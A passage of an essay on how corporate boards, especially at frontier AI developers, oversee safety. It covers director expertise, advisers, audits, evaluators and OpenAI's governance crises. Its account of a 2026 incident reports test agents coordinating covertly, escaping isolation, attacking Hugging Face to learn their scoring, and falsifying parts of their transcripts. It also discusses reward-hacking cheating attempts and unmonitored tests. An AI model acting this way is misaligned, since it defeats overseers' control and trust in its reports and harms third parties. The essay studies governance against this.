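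These were state-controlled companies in one country, with government-appointed directors, and the minutes are nearly 20 years old. But I would be surprised if boards elsewhere saw two options half the time. A director without technical knowledge can improve on this by asking management to bring a second option to every release decision, such as a release to fewer customers or a month's delay for more tests, with the case for each option.

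The closest evidence on how lay directors oversee a technical danger comes from cybersecurity. *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Lowry, Vance and Vance, three professors at Virginia Tech, describes their 38 interviews with directors, security chiefs and consultants. Most of the experts said that boards without expertise ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?" or whether the latest attack in the news could happen to them. Many such directors take their questions from lists that professional groups publish, without fully understanding them. One consultant thought the first question mattered less than "the second, and third, and fourth, and fifth".

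The researchers also asked 33 other security chiefs what share of their peers filter board reports to flatter themselves or their bosses. The median estimate was 40%. Lay directors mostly didn't see this as a problem, and some were confident they could tell when a security chief wasn't being open with them.

Much of this evidence comes from experts saying that experts are valuable, and the study didn't measure whether their companies suffered fewer attacks. Still, it is a good reason to be cautious about lists of questions, including the one above. The banker can ask whether the score depends on a scoring choice, but if the head of evaluations talks fluently for five minutes, she may not be able to tell whether he has answered, so she needs someone else who can.

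### Who counts as an expert?

Few boards have a director with AI expertise. In a Deloitte survey reported in *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025), 66% of directors and executives said their board had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous edition. AI was on the agenda of every meeting at 17% of boards and was never on the agenda at 31%. In Britain, half of more than 600 directors in an Institute of Directors poll named "limited experience" as a problem (Hinks, 2025, in *IoD*). These surveys mostly cover companies that use AI, and directors of a frontier developer probably know more. They also ask people to rate their own boards, which is a poor way to measure knowledge.

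Few S&P 500 directors have disclosed AI expertise. The share rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the share with disclosed technology expertise rose from 20% to 51%. New appointments won't change this quickly. *S&P 500 Board Composition* (Morrison, 2026) reports that boards in the index appointed 364 new independent directors in the latest year, the fewest since 2016.

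AI "expertise" can also mean very different things. Nearly half of the Fortune 100 cited AI in their directors' qualifications in 2025, but Corporate Compliance Insights (2025) reports that those qualifications ranged from running a company with AI projects to holding a certificate in AI ethics.

Shapira and Nili (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, show how such labels have become more common. They collected disclosures from large and small American companies for 2016, 2019 and 2022. The number of S&P 500 directors listed as cybersecurity experts rose from 25 in 2016 to 200 in 2019 and 723 in 2022. Of the 570 new listings since 2019, 348 appeared because the company had added cybersecurity to its table of skills, and only 199 were for directors new to the board. Only 275 of the 723 directors had biographies that described them as cybersecurity experts. One company listed three directors as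 experts after they attended a training programme.

The board of Theranos is the best-known example of one whose directors were eminent but lacked the relevant expertise. The company claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its directors at various times included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defence secretary William Perry, and General James Mattis. Two other directors had some medical knowledge. Bill Frist had been a heart surgeon before he became a senator, and William Foege had run the federal disease-control agency, but neither specialised in laboratory testing.

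Theranos's own device could perform only a few of the tests, and the company ran most of them on other manufacturers' machines. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked there, warned him that something was wrong, but Shultz believed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. A jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors.

Any of Theranos's directors could have asked whose machine ran a test, because the question requires no scientific training. But Holmes might have lied, and a former secretary of state visiting the laboratory might not have recognized the machines. A specialist in blood testing could have checked her answer. An AI developer's board should likewise look for somebody who has designed or run evaluations of recent models. A famous computer scientist who has never done this may lack the expertise the board needs, as Frist did.

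### Do expert directors help?

The law has encouraged expert directors before. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, listed American companies have had to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, why not. Edwards (2019) describes such encouragement as rare and suggests that companies might soon add cybersecurity experts for similar reasons.

Shapira and Nili give several reasons to prefer an expert on the board to one hired from outside. She can raise a problem before it becomes a crisis, and she will still be there next year to check what happened. Overconfident managers may never hire an outsider who could tell them they are wrong, but they can't avoid a director. But the pool of candidates is small, and a specialist may contribute little on other subjects. Shapira and Nili also cite research in which boards with more varied skills didn't perform better, perhaps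 because their members had too little in common to communicate well. Their own evidence on how boards work comes from six interviews.

The data on banks is better. *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016) summarises Almandoz and Tilcsik's study of 1,307 American community banks from 1996 to 2012. Overall, the share of bankers on a bank's board had no clear relation to whether the bank survived. But among banks that were growing fast, lending to unusual customers or facing intense local competition, those with a higher share were more likely to fail.

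One explanation for the failures is that the bankers were too set in their ways and too confident, and that other directors deferred to them. In IESE Insight's *Listen to the non-experts*, one chief executive said that directors with great respect for each other's experience "won't really call each other out". The article also reports that experts may hide gaps in their knowledge to meet others' expectations. But banks that already meant to take big risks may have recruited more bankers, so the bankers may not have caused all the failures.

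Like the banks that did badly, a frontier developer grows fast, does unfamiliar things and has fierce competitors. But most of the banks already had at least two bankers among about ten directors, so the study is a warning against filling a board with experts, not against appointing the first or second. The study also doesn't measure injuries or accidents. Boeing agreed in 2021 to add an expert in aircraft safety to its board, and a door plug still came off one of its planes in 2024, but one accident can't show whether the expert made others less likely.

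Deference is a problem even with one expert on the board. Shapira and Nili call it authority bias. If the board's only machine-learning researcher says that a result looks fine, a banker on the board is unlikely to keep asking questions. A chair can reduce this deference by having the expert speak last and asking her what evidence would change her mind. Two experts who disagree about AI risk would be better still, because the lay directors could hear them argue.

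Finding independent experts is harder. Shapira and Nili assume that companies can find enough experts who aren't beholden to management, and they cite a distinction that explains when this assumption fails. Expertise conflicts with independence if people gain it as insiders, but not if it is general knowledge of a subject. Knowledge of how to test the latest AI models is somewhere in between. Much of it belongs to people who work at a few developers, used to work there and hold shares, or depend on those developers for access. The board can check for shares, consulting contracts and research funding, but it can't easily check for old friendships or the hope of a future job. An expert with some ties is probably still better than no expert, as long as the other directors know about them.

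### A strict board may hear less

A board that gets better at questioning management might also give management a reason to tell it less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) uses a mathematical model to explain why.

A chief executive and a board have to choose a project, and they prefer different ones. The chief executive often has information the board lacks and can decide whether to share it. If he does, he gets better advice, which he wants, but the directors also understand the options better and are more likely to overrule him. A more independent board monitors him more closely, and if it is too independent, he keeps the information to himself. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board, because he tells it more when it interferes less.

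This is an argument about incentives, not a finding about real boards. It also judges a board by what shareholders gain, which isn't the same as public safety. The model assumes that the board can't force the chief executive to share information. Adams and Ferreira considered letting the board punish him for withholding it, but noted that directors may not know what information they need, which is the banker's difficulty. A compulsory reporting rule partly solves this by specifying in advance what must be reported, though someone with technical knowledge has to help write the rule.

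Later economic models suggest that a tougher board could be worthwhile if the company has a rule against releasing an AI model until certain results have reached the committee. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016), in *Biased Boards*, find that a somewhat friendly board is best when the chief executive knows much more than the directors and the board can't commit itself in advance. If it can, as with the release rule, a somewhat antagonistic board may be better. Baldenius and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, add that chief executives may entrench themselves by choosing complex projects, which increase their information advantage. Frontier AI is extremely complex, so it may give executives the same advantage even if nobody chose it for that reason.

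Adams and Ferreira propose separating advice from monitoring, as Germany does with its two boards. They suggest that an audit committee can partly separate the two within a single board. At an AI developer, the safety committee could do the monitoring, with sources of information that don't depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

### Advisers and internal auditors

The committee can hire its own technical adviser. It should choose her itself, give her access to the raw results under a confidentiality agreement, and have her report to the committee alone. The private advisers whom many directors already consult usually lack that access. A competent adviser would have needed perhaps an hour with the scoring records to tell the banker that the headline number for GPT-5.6 Sol was unreliable.

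Advisers can be more specialised than directors, and the committee can use one for hacking tests and another for biology. But one of Shapira and Nili's interviewees warned that "[o]nce the outside advisors' engagement is done, they're done". A year-long contract covering every major release would help. The adviser would still want a renewal, though, and Enron's lawyers showed that an outsider can find little when the company narrows the question.

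Some directors will turn to AI instead. In PwC's 2026 survey, 40% of directors said they use AI in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier. A model could compare the planned tests with the completed ones or find a footnote that contradicts the summary, though the judge in the Star case would still expect directors to read the papers. At a frontier developer, the most convenient tool is the company's own model, so directors could end up asking a model to summarise the evidence about its own safety. Another developer's model would be a better choice if the company can keep the papers confidential.

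Internal audit gives the board a permanent team inside the company. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines internal auditors as people who assess whether the company's risk management works, are independent of senior management, and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Engineers who test their own model therefore do not count as internal auditors.

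Many companies divide risk management into three lines. At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that build and release models, and the second would be the risk and safety specialists who help and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, check the other two. They might take a number from the board's slides, trace it to the original test records, and see who excluded which attempts and under what rule. They could also check whether the company ran every test it committed to in its framework. Schuett suggests they could receive whistleblowers' reports as well.

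Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud, and one in which internal audits of computer systems improved security. But better-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, and none of these studies is about dangerous AI capabilities. He also notes that internal audit adds friction, can come under senior management's influence, and depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. An auditor who knows only accounting could confirm that the evaluation team filled in its forms, but not that its evaluations were sound. Internal audit also depends on someone acting on the findings, and at Barings nobody did so in time.

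### External evaluators

An external evaluator can bring skills the company lacks and has less reason to please the company's managers. METR's review is a good example of these benefits, since METR found the problem with the headline number and published all three estimates.

But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood that these teams would check only for confidential material, and it says it didn't change any conclusions because of their review. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". The same condition applied to METR's earlier review of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

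A company has good reasons to keep technical secrets out of a public report, but they don't justify withholding evaluators' conclusions from its directors. The board could require evaluators to send their full report to the safety committee and management at the same time, including anything the company wants removed from the public version. It could also let evaluators contact the committee's chair without management's permission, and require the committee's consent before management ends their contract.

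Evaluators also see only what the developer shows them. METR relied on OpenAI for other test scores and for reports of internal incidents. It wrote that a traditional test before release can't establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading the company's monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems. So when management tells the board that an outside group has tested the model, directors should ask what the group wanted to see and didn't get.

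### Hearing from the safety staff

Most boards hear about AI from a few senior people. In the Deloitte survey, 72% of boards discussed AI with the chief information or technology officer and more than half with the chief executive, but only 12% with the chief risk officer. PwC advises boards to talk regularly with executives beyond the chief executive and chief financial officer.

The safety committee could meet the head of evaluations without other managers at every regular meeting, and occasionally meet some of the people who run the tests. Making these sessions a permanent part of the calendar helps because nobody then has to ask for a private meeting and explain why. The New York Stock Exchange already requires audit committees to meet separately with internal auditors and the outside accounting firm. The banker might start by asking, "What would you have put on this slide if you had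 written it alone?"

There is little direct evidence that such meetings uncover safety problems. They address only part of the filtering that security chiefs described, because the head of evaluations can speak more freely about the chief executive but still has her own work to defend. Junior staff may stay quiet for fear that their managers will hear what they said. Executives may also resent the meetings and, as Adams and Ferreira's model would predict, share less themselves. That risk seems worth taking at a company where the information matters this much.

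Written dissent is a cheaper check. Every paper that asks the board to approve a release could include a page where the evaluation and security teams give their strongest reasons against it. Management could respond to the page but not edit it. For the banker's slide, two sentences would have been enough: "The 11.3 hours counts every cheating attempt as a failure. I would not base a release decision on it." The page would also give directors the disagreement that the expert-heavy bank boards lacked and the second option that the Israeli boards almost never saw.

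If the company requires an objection for every release, people will start to write harmless ones. It would be better to accept "no objection" as an answer, and to list who was asked and who declined to sign. A director should notice if five releases in a row draw no objections.

The company's lawyers may dislike including a signed objection in the board's papers, because it can become a red flag. But it creates legal risk mainly for directors who don't intend to respond to it.

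## How do AI companies' boards oversee safety, and what have real crises shown?

Few AI companies publish enough about their boards for an outsider to tell whether directors ever see this kind of dissent. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more than most because both have unusual structures meant to stop investors' interests from outweighing safety. OpenAI has also been through two public crises. In 2023 its directors said the chief executive had misinformed them, and in 2026 its AI agents attacked another company.

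### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. Each has its own board, though most directors have sat on both. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board.

When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, so he was helping to oversee his own work. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were then Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said that management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release.

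The committee's position became stronger in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop it. They let it go ahead after OpenAI made commitments that included these:

- the committee can require safeguards, or halt a release, even if the model is within the risk limits in OpenAI's safety framework
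- on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits
- the committee's chair stays off the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see its information on safety
- within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair, must not be directors of the company

The commitment about profits goes well beyond the balancing the law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation. The commitment about separate directors is modest, since a committee member who sits on both boards can vote to stop a release and then have to discuss the lost revenue with the same colleagues at the company's next board meeting.

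In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the foundation's board and the committee. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he should count towards the promised two.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and warned that these numbers express only his own beliefs. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

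Christiano has the technical knowledge that most directors lack, and he is unlikely to tell the others that everything looks fine. He is also a former employee, which shows how few experts have no history with a developer. His public statement matters legally too, because he could not plausibly claim afterwards that he thought the danger was remote. However, a general fear about the industry isn't a red flag about a particular problem at OpenAI.

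### Anthropic's trust, and what other developers disclose

Anthropic relies on an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose some of its directors. The trust's handful of trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they hold a special class of shares that gives them this power. Anthropic designed the power to grow until the trustees could choose a majority of the board. It also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

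Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a senior employee called the responsible scaling officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The trustees don't approve releases, but the two officers had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead. Teligent's directors allegedly never had a compulsory report of that kind. The trust mainly affects who sits on the board, though, not what directors are told. A director chosen by the trustees still depends on management's account unless she sees the raw results or talks to the people who ran the tests.

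Google, Meta and xAI have said less about what their directors do. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind, which develops Google's models, sent serious findings to internal staff councils. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an audit and compliance committee, which also oversees the accounts of one of the world's largest companies. Meta's board has an audit and risk committee, but the company's 2025 framework left decisions about dangerous models to senior managers. xAI's 2025 framework made individual employees the "owners" of particular risks. None of the three frameworks gave a board committee the power to stop a release, which OpenAI's committee has.

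*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The gap between the typical company and the best available practice was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies got no credit for internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto over important safety decisions.

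These scores are for documents, and as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company may do more or less than it has written down. Siméon Campos, a co-author, also led the work that they use as their ideal, so it isn't surprising that every company falls short of it. The unclear vetoes are still a practical problem for directors, because a board can't properly supervise a decision if it doesn't know which manager is supposed to make it.

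### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's four layers of control.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have controls that monitor what the models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into computer systems. A separate internal team should check the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

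The last layer would give directors three sources of information instead of one. If the team that runs the controls says that everything is working, the committee can compare this with what the internal and outside auditors found. The committee would also have to do more than Delaware law requires, since it should make sure that repairs get done, not merely try.

But companies can ignore the accord without breaking any law. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could define what makes a committee independent. OpenAI's committee would be a good test of any such definition, since some of its members may also sit on the board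 of the business they oversee.

If a signatory never set up the committee and a disaster followed, a shareholder could use the accord as evidence, though she would still have to prove bad faith. Directors would find it hard to argue that they considered safety a matter for managers, because one of the company's leaders had signed a document that assigned it to the board.

### OpenAI's directors dismiss the chief executive

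On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but giving almost no details. The four directors who made the decision were OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and D'Angelo. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

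In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly know how well the processes worked.

Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist* describes one such case. Altman told the directors that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious features of GPT-4. Toner could check this without understanding the features. She asked for documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one.

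Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection. The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and the firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, they found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or security. They thought the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him. The directors had also acted quickly, without a full inquiry or letting him respond.

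Toner and WilmerHale don't necessarily contradict each other. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because of what he tells them about safety procedures without believing that the products are dangerous. But OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders can't see what the lawyers concluded about particular statements, such as the one about GPT-4.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. He didn't show Altman the memo because he expected Altman to find a way to make the problem disappear. Looking back, he thought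 the process had been rushed and the board inexperienced.

The directors had good reason to stop relying on Altman if they had caught him in a false statement about a safety approval. But they then relied on a memo that drew much of its content from one other executive. An independent investigation lasting a few weeks, and ending with Altman's side, would have tested both accounts.

Toner's defence was that Altman would have undermined the board as soon as he suspected anything. She may have been right, given how quickly the board lost control afterwards. A board that wants to investigate a powerful chief executive might therefore arrange in advance for outside lawyers it can call without the executive's knowledge.

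Outsiders can't tell from this record whether Altman deceived the directors, they misunderstood him, or some of both. To judge, they would need to know what he told the directors about the safety processes, what the minutes recorded, and what WilmerHale's full findings contain. It is clearer that the board's legal power to dismiss him had little practical effect once nearly all the staff were prepared to leave with him.

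### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone, without open internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied some private data.

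Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it does sell, played a smaller part.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's short account, published the same day as its much longer technical report. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes an earlier warning, based on messages its reporters saw. The record below draws on these sources and OpenAI's statements from July.

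| Date in 2026 | What staff knew or did | What OpenAI has said about its board |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees emailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move quickly so that releases would be on time. | Not stated |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Not stated |
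| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test, which were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. | Not stated |
| 5–7 July | After the service crashed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. | Not stated |
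| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data. | Not stated |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to agents inside OpenAI's own systems. A day later they connected the agents to Hugging Face. | Not stated |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. | Management is "regularly briefing" the safety committee on new controls. |
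| 24–28 July | Staff and outside advisers investigated. | The committee is overseeing the review, and management will go through the results with it. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its findings. | The committee provides independent oversight for the board, and the investigation and repairs have gone through OpenAI's usual safety governance. |

The statements about the board in July come from OpenAI (2026) and a spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2026). They show that the committee was involved soon after the company understood what had happened, but not whether any director had heard about the agents before 20 July.

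Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that employees raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Those concerns were too general to have served as a warning of this attack.

The most striking entry is for 27 June, when responders knew that agents were passing messages to each other through an internal service. Yet OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know this message board existed and did not grasp how significant the communication was. The people on call apparently had information that didn't reach the leaders above them, who were much closer to the problem than any director.

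OpenAI's two August accounts also differ in how they describe the early signals. In the shorter one, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some of them "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it writes "could have". "Should have" comes close to admitting that staff knew enough to act. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report showed that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

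Senator Josh Hawley went further when he opened an investigation in September, writing in a letter quoted by MeriTalk (2026) that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue anyway. This is fair if "OpenAI" means the people on call on 27 June. The claim would be much more serious if it meant the company's leaders, and there is no public evidence that it is true of the directors. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Another told The New York Times that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and recognises "a need to move faster".

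### What METR could check

Directors can't learn who knew what from METR's review, although METR is independent and took no payment, because that question was outside its scope. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR mostly looked at the last week. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so it can't vouch for it.

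Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. This was far too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Their data also missed a small part of the activity, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under review had falsified small parts of the record of what they did.

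OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review, apart from its general scope and terms. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from allowing outside reviews in future. This affected some judgment calls in the drafting, though the researchers stand by their conclusions.

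None of this makes the findings about the agents' behaviour unreliable. After the team raised questions and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and gave it more data each time. Still, a director should treat METR's report as evidence of what the agents did and look elsewhere for evidence of how the staff acted.

### Did the board have a reporting system?

On the public facts, it would be very hard to show that OpenAI's directors utterly failed to set up a system for overseeing safety. They had a safety committee led by an expert, whereas Blue Bell and Boeing allegedly had no committee for their central danger. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

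The Teligent case raises the harder question of whether anybody had to tell the committee about an incident in an internal test. OpenAI's public commitments give the committee power over releases, but that was of little use here because most of the attack came from a prototype that was never going to be released. A committee that hears about each model shortly before its release could do its job perfectly and never learn of such a prototype.

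Suppose OpenAI had required staff to tell Kolter, the committee's chair, within 24 hours whenever a model entered a system without permission. He would have heard by 6 July, by which time responders had found the intrusion into the internal service, and perhaps as early as 28 June. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. He might not have stopped anything, but he could have asked whether it was safe to resume the tests on 7 July and who had decided that it was.

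It also matters whether the committee knew what the company wasn't monitoring. OpenAI has software that reads models' working notes for signs of bad behaviour. The software covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A director with no technical knowledge could have found the gap by asking for a list of unmonitored activities.

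The missing facts are the committee's reporting rules before July, how often it discussed internal tests, and whether it had a list like that. Because the committee belongs to the foundation's board, an investor in OpenAI Group PBC would also want to know what the company's own directors were told. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a problem and who can stop a test. Those rules will help the board only if they require problems to reach the committee.

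### Could the directors rely on management?

Whether directors could rely on management depends on what management told them about the tests. On 21 July, after the agents had escaped, OpenAI still described its testing environment as "highly isolated". If directors had heard the same description in the spring, they could probably have relied on it, because engineers had tested and validated the environment and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

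The directors' position would be weaker if the committee had papers showing otherwise, such as a note that agents had reached the internet in May. As in the Clovis case, a director can't rely on a reassuring statement that her own papers contradict. If management told the directors nothing about internal tests, they have no statement to rely on, and the question is again about the reporting system. Nobody can tell which of these happened without the committee's papers.

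Kolter's expertise would not clearly count against him in Delaware, but under the German rule he might have to show that he had used it, for instance by asking how engineers had themselves tried to break out of the environment.

After the attack, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers and validate key findings. Directors can rely on such a firm to explain how the agents got in, if someone chose it with reasonable care. As Enron's narrow inquiry showed, they shouldn't rely on CrowdStrike or METR to judge whether executives had ignored warnings unless somebody asked it to look into that. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded to the early signals. The committee should find out whether the reviewers report to anyone who received the two employees' emails.

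### Which warnings were red flags?

The employees' emails warned about the right subject, and the agents later did their damage in tests without the usual monitoring. But the emails went to executives, and what executives know does not count as the board's knowledge. If Altman, who is also a director, received them, one board member knew of the warning. The Times reports that he is not closely involved in security and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions. This does not show that Brockman or Stuckey dismissed the warning. A claim against any officer would depend on whether that officer read the emails, how specific they were, and whether the officer honestly thought the existing precautions were enough.

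The observations from May and June were more specific. Agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating and getting onto the internet, which is very close to what happened in July. There is no public evidence that a report of this reached the committee. If one had, and the minutes showed that the committee did nothing, a shareholder would have a better case than the one over Boeing's lost door plug. In that case, which the court dismissed in August 2026, the link between the warnings and the missing bolts was weak. Even with a better case, the shareholder would face the unsettled question of whether directors can be liable when the company may have broken no law.

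By 20 July at the latest, OpenAI's leaders knew what their agents could do, and the committee was receiving briefings by the next day. OpenAI shut down the prototype and related models and paused some of its training. It also began requiring monitoring of every test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Under the TransUnion decision, a response on this scale would very likely protect the directors even if it proved inadequate.

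For later incidents, though, the directors can't say that nobody warned them. The Times counts about a dozen cases in which OpenAI's systems misbehaved without instructions, some involving attempts to breach US government websites. How much these cases matter for the directors depends on which happened after 20 July, whether they resembled the Hugging Face attack, and what the committee did after each one.

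Much of this should be in the committee's minutes. According to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026), Hawley asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with a wide range of documents. MeriTalk reports that his requests include communications, incident records and an explanation of why the tests continued after the first signs of trouble. These would help establish what the staff and executives knew. The committee's agendas and papers from May to July would be the most useful documents for establishing what the directors knew, even if they contain nothing about the agents.

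The attack also gave every other developer's board a warning, but on its own it was about the industry rather than their companies, much like the bankruptcies of other lenders in the Citigroup case. Google, Meta and Anthropic have since disclosed that their own models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Their directors now have warnings about their own companies and can ask management which tests are running today without anyone watching, a question OpenAI's committee may or may not have asked in time.

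## How often are directors held liable, and does it change what boards do?

An AI developer's directors would be unlikely to pay damages even if their safety committee never asked which tests were running unwatched and an agent then caused a disaster. A shareholder has to get through several stages before a Delaware court hears any witnesses, and most oversight claims fail at one of them. The best-known claims that got through, against the directors of Boeing and Meta, ended in settlements that insurers paid.

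### From the demand for records to the motion to dismiss

In the worse version of the banker's story, an AI agent broke into a supplier's network in September, the safety committee only "noted" it, and the agent broke into a hospital's network in December. A shareholder who reads about the hospital doesn't know what the committee knew, so her lawyer starts by asking for the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. This section lets shareholders inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Shareholders' lawyers regularly use this right to collect evidence against directors, according to Perkins Coie's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025).

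Suppose she gets the September minutes. The claim belongs to the company, so she must ask the board to sue unless asking would be futile. Shareholders seldom ask, because a request concedes that the board can judge it fairly, and courts usually respect a refusal. To show futility, she has to go through the current directors one by one. As LexBlog sets out the test, at least half of them must fit one of these descriptions:

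- the director gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct
- the director faces a substantial likelihood of liability
- the director isn't independent of someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability

Oversight claims usually depend on how likely directors are to be held liable. If the charter has the usual exculpation clause, showing that likelihood requires specific facts suggesting that each of those directors acted in bad faith.

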